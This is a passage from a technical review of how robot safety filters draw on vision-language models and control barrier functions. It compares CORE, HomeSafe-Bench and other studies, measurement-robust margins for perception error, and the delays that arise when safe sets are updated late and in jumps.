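SAM 3, a model that segments images from text prompts, then finds the pixels for each named class. The software takes all pixels that match a safe predicate, removes any that also match an unsafe one, and uses depth data to project the rest onto a floor map with 20 cm cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half of its observations were safe.

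The simulated trials took place in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. Each setting had two tasks in which the robot's ordinary controller steered towards a danger, such as a working forklift, and two harmless tasks. Each method ran each task five times, for 60 trials in all. An "oracle" version of CORE received the correct rules from the researchers in advance. A "no context" version used rules that a language model had written before the run without seeing the place. A geometric filter only avoided obstacles. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of trials.

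| Method | Safe tasks completed (of 30) | Unsafe tasks prevented (of 30) | Context failures | Grounding failures | Enforcement failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 30 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CORE | 29 | 28 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No context | 28 | 5 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Geometric | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In a context failure, the rules were wrong. In a grounding failure, the software put them in the wrong place, and in an enforcement failure, the robot broke a correctly placed rule. CORE's rates for these failures were 3.3%, 1.7% and 0%, respectively. In both context failures, the vision-language model produced the necessary rule too late to prevent the unsafe movement. The grounding failure occurred in a harmless task, where the researchers report that noise in the depth data created "ghost obstacles" that blocked the robot's way.

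They then ran 30 laboratory trials on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. CORE succeeded in 86.6% of both the safe and the unsafe tasks, while the geometric filter prevented no unsafe task. The reported failure rates were 3.9% for context, 9.0% for grounding and 0% for enforcement. These rates don't correspond to whole numbers of trials out of 30, but the description fits one context failure and three grounding failures. The context failure was an overly strict rule that stopped the robot on a harmless task, so both failures on unsafe tasks must have come from grounding.

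The dangerous failures were rule errors in simulation and location errors on the real robot, where depth data are noisier. With two dangerous failures in each setting, the results only suggest a difference. The evidence that enforcement did not fail is stronger, because the barrier function enforced the set it received in all 90 trials. Every failure came from an error in that set.

The researchers also compared compressed versions of five vision-language models on 100 images from their experimental settings. They scored how often each model produced the right safe and unsafe predicates.

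| Model | Safe predicates right | Unsafe predicates right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 67% |
| Llava 13B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (used in CORE) | 91% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 77% | 73% |
| Llava 34B | 49% | 56% |

Llava 13B scored zero because its output did not follow the required format. Gemma 3 27B's score on unsafe predicates fell to 80% without the instructions on when each operator applies. Without a written justification before the answer, its score fell to 77% on unsafe predicates and 61% on safe ones. CORE still prevented 28 of 30 unsafe tasks with a model that was right in 85% of images, because the robot takes several images as it approaches a danger. The researchers use this effect to build a probabilistic guarantee for whole journeys.

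### The right object with the wrong shape

CORE counts shape errors as grounding failures, although the detector doesn't cause them. For AROUND, the software widens the object's outline in the image with a 50-pixel kernel, which adds about 25 pixels on each side. Those 25 pixels cover a greater width the farther away the object is. With the focal length of Spot's camera, they cover 14 cm at 3 m and 32 cm at 7 m, the nearest and farthest distances at which CORE uses measurements. With the simulated camera, they cover 27 cm and 64 cm.

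In one simulated task, the danger extended 1 m from a forklift, so the widened outline did not reach far enough to the sides. Towards the camera it may have reached much farther, because a few pixels of distant floor cover a long stretch of ground. The forbidden region therefore depends on where the robot stood when it took the picture, although the forklift is equally dangerous from every side. An operator defined in metres on the floor map would remove this dependence, which would remain even with a perfect outline of the forklift.

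Brunke and colleagues' robot arm works in three dimensions and avoids this problem, but the smooth surfaces it uses to represent objects are only approximate. A laptop is hard to enclose in one such surface without including a lot of empty space, so the researchers fit one to the keyboard and another to the screen. The column of space above them matches the rule "not above", but whether it matches the danger depends on how far water splashes when a cup tips over beside the laptop, which can't be determined from a camera image.

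### Why better detection does not supply a missing rule

In one of the five runs past a wet floor sign in the simulated hospital, CORE's vision-language model listed a bin and a table as obstacles and the floor as safe. The sign was visible in the image, but the model's output included the justification that there were no hazards. SAM 3 searches only for the classes on the list, so even a perfect segmentation model would have outlined only the bin, the table and the floor.

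CORE's one protection against such gaps is that it treats a place as safe only if a safe predicate covers it, so the robot would still not have driven into the sign itself, which is not floor. But the danger was on the floor around the sign, which was on the safe list.

If the two errors are independent, a model that lists the right dangers in 85% of images and a detector that finds 90% of the listed objects will both succeed in about 77% of images. Better detection can raise this to 85% at most.

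It is harder to tell why the model left out the sign. It may have failed to detect the sign, or detected it but not classed it as relevant. When one network does both, its output doesn't show which step failed. In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute most such failures to perception. They argue that vision-language models have enough safety knowledge but attend to the wrong parts of a cluttered scene, and tested this by adding correct bounding boxes for the relevant objects to the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B.

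The share of dangerous scenes in which it named the right risk rose from 33% to 52%. This partly supports their view, since attention to the right objects made a large difference. But the boxes also showed the model which objects mattered, which a detector could not do, and the model still failed to name the right risk in almost half of the scenes. A model of the same size trained on both safety reasoning and locating objects reached 64% without boxes. *TSHA* (2026), a benchmark of indoor hazards, found persistent weaknesses in current vision-language models, especially when they must identify hazards without a list to choose from.

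Location errors remain a problem even when the rule is right. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared learned filters that all received the correct rule as a sentence. Some also received the true positions of the obstacles, while others had to infer them from images. The filters with true positions completed more tasks and collided no more often than the image-based ones, which still collided often in a grabbing task and a wiping task. One suspected cause is a step that averages the image features and may discard information about where things are. The obvious remedy is better perception, since better safety reasoning would not help a filter that already has the right rule.

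### The cost of false constraints

A system could avoid omissions by forbidding almost everything. Containment would then hold, since a smaller given safe set fits more easily inside the true one, but the robot could do almost nothing. For every 100 real constraints, Brunke and colleagues' better prompting method adds about 66 that are not on their reference list. Each extra constraint may block a harmless path and makes it more likely that no command satisfies all the constraints at once.

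*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) tested a simulated mobile robot that receives its rules from a user. In tasks with exclusion zones, such as avoiding a swimming pool or a rug, an earlier method drew the forbidden areas so large that the robot ran out of time in 45% of runs. With the newer method's more accurate outlines, it ran out of time in 5%. Even with its larger areas, the earlier method broke the user's rule in 30% of runs, while the newer method never did. A forbidden area can be too large on one side of an object and still leave a gap on the other.

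False alarms also distort safety scores. On the benchmark of Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini flagged 88% of the dangerous scenes, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro. But it also flagged 55% of the harmless ones, compared with 25% for Gemini 3 Pro, and named the right risk in only 39% of the dangerous scenes. Part of its high detection rate therefore came from flagging scenes indiscriminately. A filter built on it would often stop the robot for the wrong reason, and a constraint around the wrong object leaves the real hazard unguarded.

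### Scoring the rule and the location separately

A test set can separate wrong rules from wrong positions if it contains a reference list of rules and a reference position for every object. The tester replaces one part of the system at a time with the reference and sees which failures disappear. Existing experiments cover all four combinations of model or reference rules with model or reference positions, though on different tasks.

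| Rules | Object positions | Errors that can remain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | Shape, enforcement | *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, filters with true obstacle positions |
| Reference | System's own | Location, shape, enforcement | Ravichandran and colleagues, oracle: 1 failure in 60 |
| System's own | Reference | Rule, shape, enforcement | Lu and colleagues, small model with correct boxes: right risk in 52% of scenes (no robot, so rule errors only) |
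| System's own | System's own | All | Ravichandran and colleagues, CORE: 3 failures in 60 |

HomeSafe-Bench, the test set of Lu and colleagues, comes closest to a ready-made test that separates these two errors. It has 512 images of dangerous household scenes and 272 of safe ones, each with an instruction such as heating food in a microwave. Separate scores record whether a model flags a danger, whether it names the right one, how well it locates the relevant objects and how often it flags a safe scene. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 87% of the dangerous scenes but named the right risk in only 61%, so scoring only whether it flagged a danger would have missed many rule errors.

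The location score is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.52 for the objects that impose a safety constraint. This score is ambiguous for a safety filter. A box that covers 52% of the object and nothing else scores 0.52 and leaves almost half of the object unprotected. A box that covers the whole object but is 1.92 times as large gets the same score, yet it satisfies containment and only takes up extra space. A test for safety filters should report the uncovered share of the true region and the excess area separately, and measure both in three dimensions.

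*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) separates the skills by answer format, reporting accuracy on one of Google DeepMind's robot safety benchmarks for text, points and boxes. Each question includes the rules, such as not handling liquids. Both the robotics model and the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash were very accurate in text. The robotics model was better at pointing, but the general model was better at drawing boxes. Knowing a rule and marking where it applies are therefore different abilities, and improving one may not improve the other.

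Hansen and Xu (2026) reported in July, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, that the next version made significant gains on the same benchmark. In its documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind nevertheless forbids using the model in safety-critical applications, such as healthcare and transport. An engineer who let the model supply the safe set there would be breaking the developer's terms.

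Other benchmarks vary only one factor. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs dangerous scenes with safe twins that have the same layout and require the same movements. If a robot can do the task and goes ahead in both scenes, the fault lies in its judgement or in its failure to recognise the detail that differs. Training only on safe examples made the tested models more skilful without teaching them to hold back, so they also became better at carrying out the dangerous version.

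*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varies the scene, the wording of the instruction and the camera image independently across 66 simulated scenarios. A change in lighting or viewpoint leaves the physical scene unchanged, so any loss of safety must come from perception. In these tests, changes to the scene or the image reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording did, although ambiguous and manipulative instructions also clearly reduced it. The models tested control the robot directly, and nobody has yet run the same tests on a filter with a learned safe set.

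### Who decides what counts as dangerous?

All these scores depend on a reference, and the reference for a rule is somebody's judgement. In the CORE trials, the researchers chose the six unsafe tasks and wrote the oracle's rules. One of the tasks was crossing a lawn beside a pavement, which is more impolite than dangerous.

Feng and colleagues leave the choice of rule to the user, who might say "don't go under the standing desk". A language model translates the sentence into a fixed form that specifies the constraint type, object, distance and speed limit. GPT-4o did this correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, so it produced no wrong rule. This solves much of the translation problem, but the user has to think of every danger. If they forget to mention a pool, the robot could follow every instruction and still drive into it.

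Accident records are a source that depends on neither the user nor the model. For *HomeSafe-Bench*, which shares its name with Lu and colleagues' benchmark but is a different one, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) drew on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, supplemented by a language model's survey of household dangers. They produced 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous, and two people annotated each one. For 238 of them, the annotators disagreed on a category or differed too much on the timing, and the researchers had these annotated again to reach a consensus. The boundaries of a danger were often unclear even with shared guidelines. Hospital data also record what happens to people, whereas a robot may make mistakes that no person would.

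Lu and colleagues based their reference on 33 principles from occupational safety guidance and earlier robot benchmarks. A vision-language model designed the scenes, people checked them, and another vision-language model decided whether an answer matched the reference. If these models fail to recognize the same danger as the model under test, that danger may never appear in the test, and the people who check the finished scenes will not notice that it is missing.

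Agreement between people and software can also make a safety rule seem better validated than it is. *SafeStage* (2026) compared automatic safety labels with human judgements on 240 simulated robot runs. The software found 98.8% of the runs that people had labelled unsafe, and people agreed with 95.8% of its unsafe labels. But the reviewers saw each task's safety requirement along with the video, so they judged whether the robot had broken the requirement, not whether it was the right one. *SafeStage* also does not treat the human labels as physical truth, because brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see on video.

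The simplest improvement is to have someone other than the system under test decide which constraints apply. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) has scored recorded robot movements from 24 models against specifications from outside the robot's own software. Brunke and colleagues' 40 filtered trajectories could be scored the same way, against constraints that other people wrote before seeing the model's answers. Those people would have to decide, for example, whether a cup of water may pass over a roll of paper towels.

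## How much perception error can a safety margin absorb?

Some perception errors can be measured as distances, such as when the system places a laptop 8 cm too far away. If an engineer knows that such errors never exceed some bound ε, the filter can keep the robot far enough back to be safe for every position within the bound. Control theorists have worked out how much extra margin this takes, both for errors in the estimate of the robot's state and for errors in the estimated boundary of the safe set.

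### The measurement-robust condition

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, considered a robot that works out its state from indirect measurements such as camera images. The true state is x, but the filter receives only an estimate x̂ at most ε away from it. The barrier condition can be written as c(x, u) ≥ 0, where

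c(x, u) = r(x) + s(x)u + α(h(x))

Here r = ∇h·f is the rate at which h changes when the command is zero, and s = ∇h·g is the effect of each component of the command on that rate. The filter can compute c only at x̂, but safety requires c to be non-negative at x.

The difference between the two values depends on how steeply r, s and α(h) vary with the state. A function with Lipschitz constant K changes by at most Kε when the state moves by ε. If the constants of r, α(h) and s are K₁, K₂ and K₃, then

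|c(x, u) − c(x̂, u)| ≤ ε(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖)

The size of the command, ‖u‖, appears because u multiplies s. The filter therefore requires

r(x̂) + s(x̂)u − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)), with a = ε(K₁ + K₂) and b = εK₃

Any command that meets this stricter condition at the estimated state also meets the ordinary condition at the true state, so the invariance theorem applies to the real robot. If such a command always exists, h is a measurement-robust CBF.

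For the cup, r is zero and s is 1 everywhere, so K₁ and K₃ are both zero. With α(h) = 2h, K₂ is 2, and the condition becomes u − 2ε ≥ −2h, or

u ≥ −2(h − ε)

With ε = 0.08 m, the allowed approach speed at a perceived p of 0.30 m falls from 0.40 to 0.24 m/s. The cup stops at a perceived p of 0.18 m, which is where the real danger zone began in the misplaced-laptop example. Here the extra term has the same effect as moving the boundary outwards by ε.

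The term b‖u‖ matters when the robot can move in several directions. Suppose the robot has to move the cup around a vase. The direction that leads away from the vase depends on where the cup is, so if the estimated position is wrong, a command that seems to go past the vase may move the cup partly towards it. A faster command makes this unintended approach faster.

This term also turns the QP into a second-order cone program (SOCP). A QP needs constraints that are linear in u, but the new constraint requires a linear expression in u to be at least b‖u‖, which describes a cone. The SOCP is still convex, so any locally optimal solution is also globally optimal.

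If b is at least as large as ‖s(x̂)‖, a stronger command adds at least as much uncertainty as margin. No command then helps, and the condition holds only if the robot's motion without a command already satisfies it. Dean and colleagues use this to calculate the largest tolerable error at each state:

ε < max{ ‖s(x)‖ / 2K₃, (r(x) + α(h(x))) / 2(K₁ + K₂) }

An engineer can treat this as an accuracy requirement for the perception system. For the cup, K₃ is zero and there is no upper limit, because an arm with unlimited speed can always back away.

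### Tests on a Segway

Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, with a safe set that limited its tilt. When they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured tilt angle, the vehicle left the safe set under the ordinary filter but not under the robust one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the position and tilt from a virtual camera. In that test, the largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. The researchers also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss a steeper slope in between.

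In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a real Segway that had to stay within 2 m of its starting point. A stereo camera estimated its position, and they set ε to 0.4 m after comparing those estimates with motion-capture data. A user then drove the Segway forwards at 1 m/s. With the ordinary filter, the true position crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds while the estimated position stayed inside, so the filter's own data showed no violation, as in the case of the misplaced laptop. With the robust filter, both positions stayed inside. The SOCP ran 250 times a second on the vehicle, so the extra computation is not an obstacle. The comparison is one straight-line drive with each filter, so it can't show how often the error would exceed 0.4 m elsewhere.

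### When the error exceeds the bound

A measurement-robust CBF needs ε in advance and guarantees nothing if the error is larger. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, proposed a robust CBF that an engineer can build without knowing ε. Its condition is

r(x̂) + s(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁‖s(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖s(x̂)‖²

where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the engineer chooses. The proof treats an error in the state as an error in the command. Let d be the largest possible difference between the command the filter gives and the one it would have given with the true state. If d is at most γ₁, the robot stays in the original safe set. If d is larger, the robot may leave that set, but it stays in the larger set where

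h ≥ α⁻¹(−(d − γ₁)² / 4γ₂)

For the cup, the condition is u ≥ −2h + γ₁ + γ₂. An 8 cm position error changes the command by at most 0.16 m/s. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.04, the formula guarantees that the cup goes no more than 4.5 cm into the danger zone. The cup settles 4 cm inside, compared with 8 cm under the ordinary filter. With γ₁ = 0.16, it does not enter the danger zone.

The general theorem has two thresholds for the state error. Below the first, the original set stays invariant. Between the two, a larger set does, and above the second the theorem gives no guarantee. The engineer can design the filter without knowing the size of the error, ε, but needs it to know which case applies.

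Nanayakkara and colleagues also compared the two methods on a simple unstable system that started slightly outside its safe set. Once the error exceeded a certain size, the state grew without limit under the measurement-robust controller but stayed bounded under theirs. Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ do not always help, because they can make the command react sharply to small changes in the estimate, which increases d and lowers both thresholds.

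### From the robot's position to the boundary

These results assume that the boundary of the safe set is correct and the robot's position is wrong. When a camera supplies the safe set, the boundary may be wrong as well. For the cup, an error in the boundary has the same effect as an error in position, but in general a boundary can be wrong by different amounts in different places, and the direction it faces can also be wrong.

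Long, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation*, handled both errors for a simulated wheeled robot that learned the shapes of obstacles from laser scans while it drove. If h̃ is the estimated barrier function, e₁ bounds the error in its value and e₂ bounds the error in its gradient, the condition is

∇h̃·(f + gu) − e₂‖f + gu‖ + α(h̃ − e₁) ≥ 0

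The value error moves the boundary by e₁. The gradient error adds a term that grows with speed, so the problem is again an SOCP. If the gradient error e₂ is zero, the problem reduces to a QP with a shifted boundary. With this filter, the robot reached its goal in all eight test environments. It failed in three with a filter that ignored both errors, sometimes because it hit an obstacle.

The same condition could apply to the system of Ravichandran and colleagues, where h is the distance to the edge of a region on the floor. If every point on the edge is within ε of its true position, the distance is also wrong by at most ε. The gradient is harder to bound because it points away from the nearest edge. Halfway between two hazards, a one-centimetre error can change which one is nearer and reverse the gradient. A value of e₂ that allows for this limits the robot's speed in every direction, including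 harmless ones.

*Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* (Agrawal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies a margin to a whole map. A robot that tracks its own movement by camera accumulates small errors, so the older parts of its map shift out of place. Agrawal and colleagues call a map correct if all the space it marks as free really is free, which is the containment premise. With every new image, their software shrinks the free space by the possible error in its estimate of the latest movement.

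The correction shrinks the free space instead of enlarging obstacles, because enlarged obstacles would keep growing until they filled the map. The removed space becomes unknown, and another camera view can restore it. In eight simulated rooms, uncorrected maps marked between 6% and 60% of the points on real obstacles as free. Corrected maps marked at most 3% as free, but they also contained less free space.

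### Errors that no margin covers

Agrawal and colleagues assume that the camera detects every obstacle in its field of view. They note that depth cameras often miss glass and textureless surfaces, but they do not address this problem. If the camera looks straight through a glass door, the map may show free space for metres behind it, and shrinking that space by a few centimetres would still leave the door inside it.

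The same applies when the perception system misses the laptop altogether. Suppose the nearest hazard on the list is a candle 1.50 m from the cup, on the side opposite the laptop. With the 10 cm clearance, the filter computes a margin of 1.40 m when the real margin to the laptop is 0.20 m. An error bound would have to be at least 1.20 m to cover this, and more as the cup moves towards the laptop and away from the candle. Nobody knows where a missed object is, so the margin would have to apply everywhere, and the arm could hardly move. If the list contains no hazards, there is no boundary to shift and no finite ε is enough.

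If a rule is missing, the filter also has no constraint to tighten, however accurately the perception system locates the laptop. Confusing two objects is an intermediate case. If two laptops are a metre apart and the perception system marks the wrong one, the error is a metre, while the usual error may be 2 cm. A margin chosen for the usual error is too small, and a one-metre margin is impractical.

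*Language as a Sensor* (2026), a paper on locating objects from spoken or written descriptions, identifies two weaknesses in existing models that match phrases to objects in 3D scenes. These models give no calibrated uncertainty about the match, and they cannot reason about objects absent from their scene data. So they provide no reliable ε for the objects they find and no warning about objects missing from the data.

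### Where the bound comes from

Each theorem assumes that the error stays within the bound at every moment. In practice, researchers get the bound from data or from a statistical model. Cosner and colleagues measured it with motion capture. Long and colleagues based their bounds on a table of average errors, although the theorem needs the largest error, and left calculating the bounds to future work. Agrawal and colleagues assumed normally distributed movement errors and cut off the tails, which is one reason their corrected maps still contained a few violations.

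Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning theory mostly bounds the average error, while safety requires a bound at each state. They use a model in which the error at a state is at most

Lγ + σ/√n

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, L reflects how quickly the correct answer changes nearby, and σ reflects the noise in the labels. It follows that engineers should collect the most data where the tolerable error is smallest. However, the statistical result behind this model holds with high probability at one fixed state, and the paper acknowledges that extending it to a whole region is difficult.

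When ε is an estimate, an error below ε still implies safety, but the claim that the error stays below ε rests on a sample. If ε is the largest error in a thousand test images, the error on the next image may exceed it, particularly in another room or in different light. If the bound holds only with some probability, so does the safety guarantee.

A single number may not describe perception error well. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) found that a four-legged robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%. The error could reach 36 cm after 2 m and would keep growing, so they used a bound that increased during each run.

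Another possible source is the model's own confidence, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* that a VLM's stated uncertainty comes from the same parameters as its answer and inherits the same bias. A model that consistently confuses two laptops may therefore report little uncertainty about either. They instead use a separate statistical model to estimate each query's uncertainty from similar queries in a held-out set. This improved calibration and task performance, but the estimates depend on how closely the new scene resembles the held-out ones.

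### What large margins cost

An engineer who doubts that ε is large enough can increase it, but the robot then has less room to move. To pass between two laptops, the cup needs a gap of more than 2 × (0.10 + ε) metres. That is 20 cm with perfect perception, 36 cm with ε = 0.08 m, and 1 m with the ε = 0.4 m that Cosner and colleagues needed for their Segway. Few tables have that much free space, and a large enough margin may leave no command that satisfies all the constraints.

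In a simulation by Nanayakkara and colleagues, a robot in a corridor had to follow a winding path that partly left the corridor. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of only 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle and did not follow the path, even where the path was safe.

Some of this caution comes from how the measurement-robust condition bounds error. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the estimated state is 1 and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The measurement-robust condition has no solution there, yet the command u = 2 is safe for every state in the range. The condition uses Lipschitz constants to bound each term separately, so it guards against a combination of worst values that no single state produces. The paper's method checks only combinations that can occur,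 and it finds the safe command.

Even an exact method has to find one command that works for every state the robot might be in. If the robot might be slightly left or right of an obstacle's centre, the best direction to steer depends on which side it is on. Rober and colleagues compared filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. The table shows the results of 1,000 flights per filter with position errors of up to 0.3 m, more than the obstacle's radius.

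| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 17.7% | 0% |
| Robust CBF, small γ₁ and γ₂ (0.2) | 15.5% | 0% |
| Robust CBF, larger γ₁ and γ₂ (1.0) | 3.8% | 0% |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 0% | 2.0% |
| Rober and colleagues' worst-case filter | 0% | 0% |
| Rober and colleagues' learned filter | 0% | 0% |

Tan and colleagues' method was safe but took 45 milliseconds per step, compared with about half a millisecond for the ordinary filter. Rober and colleagues' worst-case filter allows for the error only in the part of the condition that does not depend on the command. This avoids the conflict between left and right but leaves a gap in the proof, so the software has to run a check after choosing each command. Their learned filter, which replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, was the fastest of the safe methods to compute but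 has no formal guarantee.

The researchers also tested the learned filter on the four-legged robot, adding an artificial 15 cm sideways error to the drift. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten runs, compared with seven out of ten with the ordinary filter. They had set the filter's error bound to cover both the drift, which they had measured in earlier runs, and the added sideways error.

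## Does the guarantee survive when the safe set changes late and in jumps?

A margin for position error protects against a misplaced boundary, but even a correctly placed boundary can arrive too late. A vision-language model may need several seconds to process a camera image while the robot keeps moving. The software then replaces the old safe set in a single step, and the robot may already be outside the new one.

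### Why the theorem does not cover an update

The proof of the invariance theorem uses the filter's limit on how fast h can fall to derive a lower bound on h. This step is valid only if h changes continuously over time. When the software replaces h₁ with h₂, the margin jumps from h₁(x) to h₂(x), and a limit on the rate of change does not restrict the size of that jump.

When someone slides the laptop 5 cm towards a cup held 12 cm away, as in the earlier example, the filter can satisfy the barrier condition just before and just after the update, but the cup is now in the forbidden zone.

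Control theorists call a system hybrid if its state changes both continuously and in jumps. Suppose the software replaces the barrier function at times t₁, t₂ and so on, and hᵢ is in force from tᵢ to tᵢ₊₁. If the robot starts with h₀ ≥ 0, two conditions keep it in the current set at all times:

- Between updates: ḣᵢ ≥ −α(hᵢ).
- At each update: if hᵢ(x) ≥ 0 at the robot's present state x, then hᵢ₊₁(x) ≥ 0 as well.

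The second condition is the update premise applied at the instant the safe set is replaced. It does not contain the command u, so no command at that instant can make it hold. The robot must have kept enough distance beforehand.

Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems*, proved invariance for a broad class of hybrid systems and knew of no comparable earlier safety filter for such systems. They set separate conditions for continuous motion and for jumps, because a state inside the set can jump out of it. In their example, a pendulum hits a wall, and the controller chooses both the force during the swing and how strongly the pendulum bounces, so it has some influence over the jump. A safety filter has no such influence when a VLM determines the next set.

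*Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions* (2025) uses a version of the theorem for functions with kinks. The distance to the nearest of several obstacles has a kink wherever two obstacles are equally near, because its gradient changes direction there. These functions are still continuous, so the theorem does not cover a jump in time. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) defines h on the states of the robot and the obstacles together, so the robot's safe region moves as the obstacles do. This works for a hazard that moves continuously and whose motion the engineer can model, but not for one that the software discovers late.

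*Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortes, 2024) shows that, for systems whose equations of motion change abruptly, a filter is generally unsafe if it enforces only the constraints active at the current state. The paper's own filter also accounts for the inactive constraints, but those constraints must be known.

An engineer might try to avoid the jump by moving the boundary gradually. If h depends on time, the barrier condition becomes

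∂h/∂t + ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h)

Suppose the software spreads the laptop's 5 cm shift over 0.1 seconds. The boundary then approaches the cup at 0.5 m/s, and at a margin of 2 cm the filter requires the arm to retreat at 0.46 m/s or more. If the arm can do this, the cup never crosses the gradually moving boundary, and the theorem holds. But the real laptop was 7 cm from the cup before the retreat began, so the cup was already in the real danger zone.

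### When an update is harmless

An update cannot put the robot outside the safe set if the new set contains the old one. A robot that starts in a small area known to be safe and only adds to it therefore meets the update condition automatically. Containment is harder to maintain under this rule, because any place the system accepts must stay safe for as long as the robot operates.

The software can also remove a region safely if the robot is far enough away. Suppose the camera takes an image that shows a danger, and the new set takes effect τ seconds later. The robot moves towards the danger at speed v and can brake at a rate a. It stops in time if its distance from the region when the camera took the image was more than

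vτ + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the robot covers before the update, which ensures that the robot is still in the new set when the update arrives. The second is the braking distance. Without it, the robot could be inside the new set but moving too fast to stay there. If the danger itself approaches at speed w, the required distance grows by w(τ + v/a).

The ordinary filter does not maintain this distance, because it lets the robot come arbitrarily close to the current boundary, where even a small reduction of the safe set can leave the robot outside. If no update lowers h at the robot's position by more than Δ, the engineer can require h ≥ Δ instead of h ≥ 0, and one update then cannot make h negative. But the robot must return to h ≥ Δ before the next update, and it may not be able to if the hazard keeps approaching.

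### CORE's assumption and the rules that came too late

In CORE, the mobile-robot system that builds its own map of dangers, Ravichandran and colleagues assume that the update condition holds. Their first assumption is that, while the robot is in the safe set, an update of h "cannot instantaneously classify the robot's current position as unsafe". They explain that perception must therefore identify a dangerous region before the robot enters it, but the filter does not enforce this.

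They also argue that the control loop and the perception loop can be analysed separately, because perception is nearly 100 times slower. This justifies treating the map as fixed between updates, but it does not help when the map updates. Until the new map arrives, a fast controller only follows the old map more accurately.

The assumption can also conflict with containment. A system that never updated its map would always satisfy the assumption, however dangerous the map became. An update that correctly marks a danger under the robot violates it, even though the update improves the map. This happened in both rule errors in CORE's simulated trials, where the VLM produced the necessary rule too late and containment had already failed when it arrived. When h suddenly becomes negative, an engineer should therefore assume that the robot may have been in danger for some time before the filter detected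 it.

A late update also affects the claim that the filter always has a solution, which Ravichandran and colleagues base on the robot's ability to stand still. With their equations of motion, a command of zero satisfies the barrier condition only if h is not negative. They use α(h) = 0.25h, so if an update puts the robot 0.5 m inside a forbidden region, the filter requires it to move towards the nearest edge at 0.125 m/s or more. Standing still then violates the constraint, and the filter has a solution only if the robot can move out at that speed.

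Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, varied when a new constraint arrived. A person told a simulated robot in a home gym to avoid the floor mat and weights, and a detector located them in the camera image. The software only added forbidden regions, so the safe set could only shrink. Their filter uses reachability analysis, which computes every state from which the robot cannot avoid a forbidden region. Recomputing these states for the new region took 3 seconds in this test.

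The person gave the command 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run. At 12 seconds, the robot could no longer avoid the area completely, and the filter could only steer it out as fast as possible. A path planner given the same information but no filter failed even with the command at 9 seconds, because the robot slowed down but could not turn fast enough. Because the filter accounted for the robot's limits, it could use later warnings, but it still needed its 3 seconds. These results come from one simulated room, and a person supplied the rule, so the delay did not include the time a model would need to notice the danger.

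### How far does the robot travel before a new rule takes effect?

Ravichandran and colleagues found that CORE takes 5.16 seconds on average to get from image to command. The VLM takes 4.37 seconds to produce the rules, grounding takes 0.75 seconds and the filter takes 0.04 seconds. CORE uses depth measurements only between 3 m and 7 m from the robot. Nearer objects block the camera's view and make the VLM's answers less reliable, and depth estimates get worse beyond 7 m.

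The table applies the formula for the required distance, assuming the robot brakes at 0.5 m/s² and the danger does not move. The VLM starts each image as soon as it finishes the last, so each extra image adds 4.37 seconds. A rule comes one image late if the VLM misses the danger once or if the danger appears just after the camera takes a picture, and two images late if both happen.

| Speed | Danger found in the first image | One image late | Two images late |
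|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m/s | 1.9 m | 3.5 m | 5.0 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.8 m | 5.0 m | 7.2 m |
| 1 m/s | 6.2 m | 10.5 m | 14.9 m |

A robot that first sees a danger at 7 m can tolerate at most one late image at 0.5 m/s and none at 1 m/s. A faster model would not help with a danger that appears less than 3 m away, because CORE discards measurements at that distance rather than adding them to the map.

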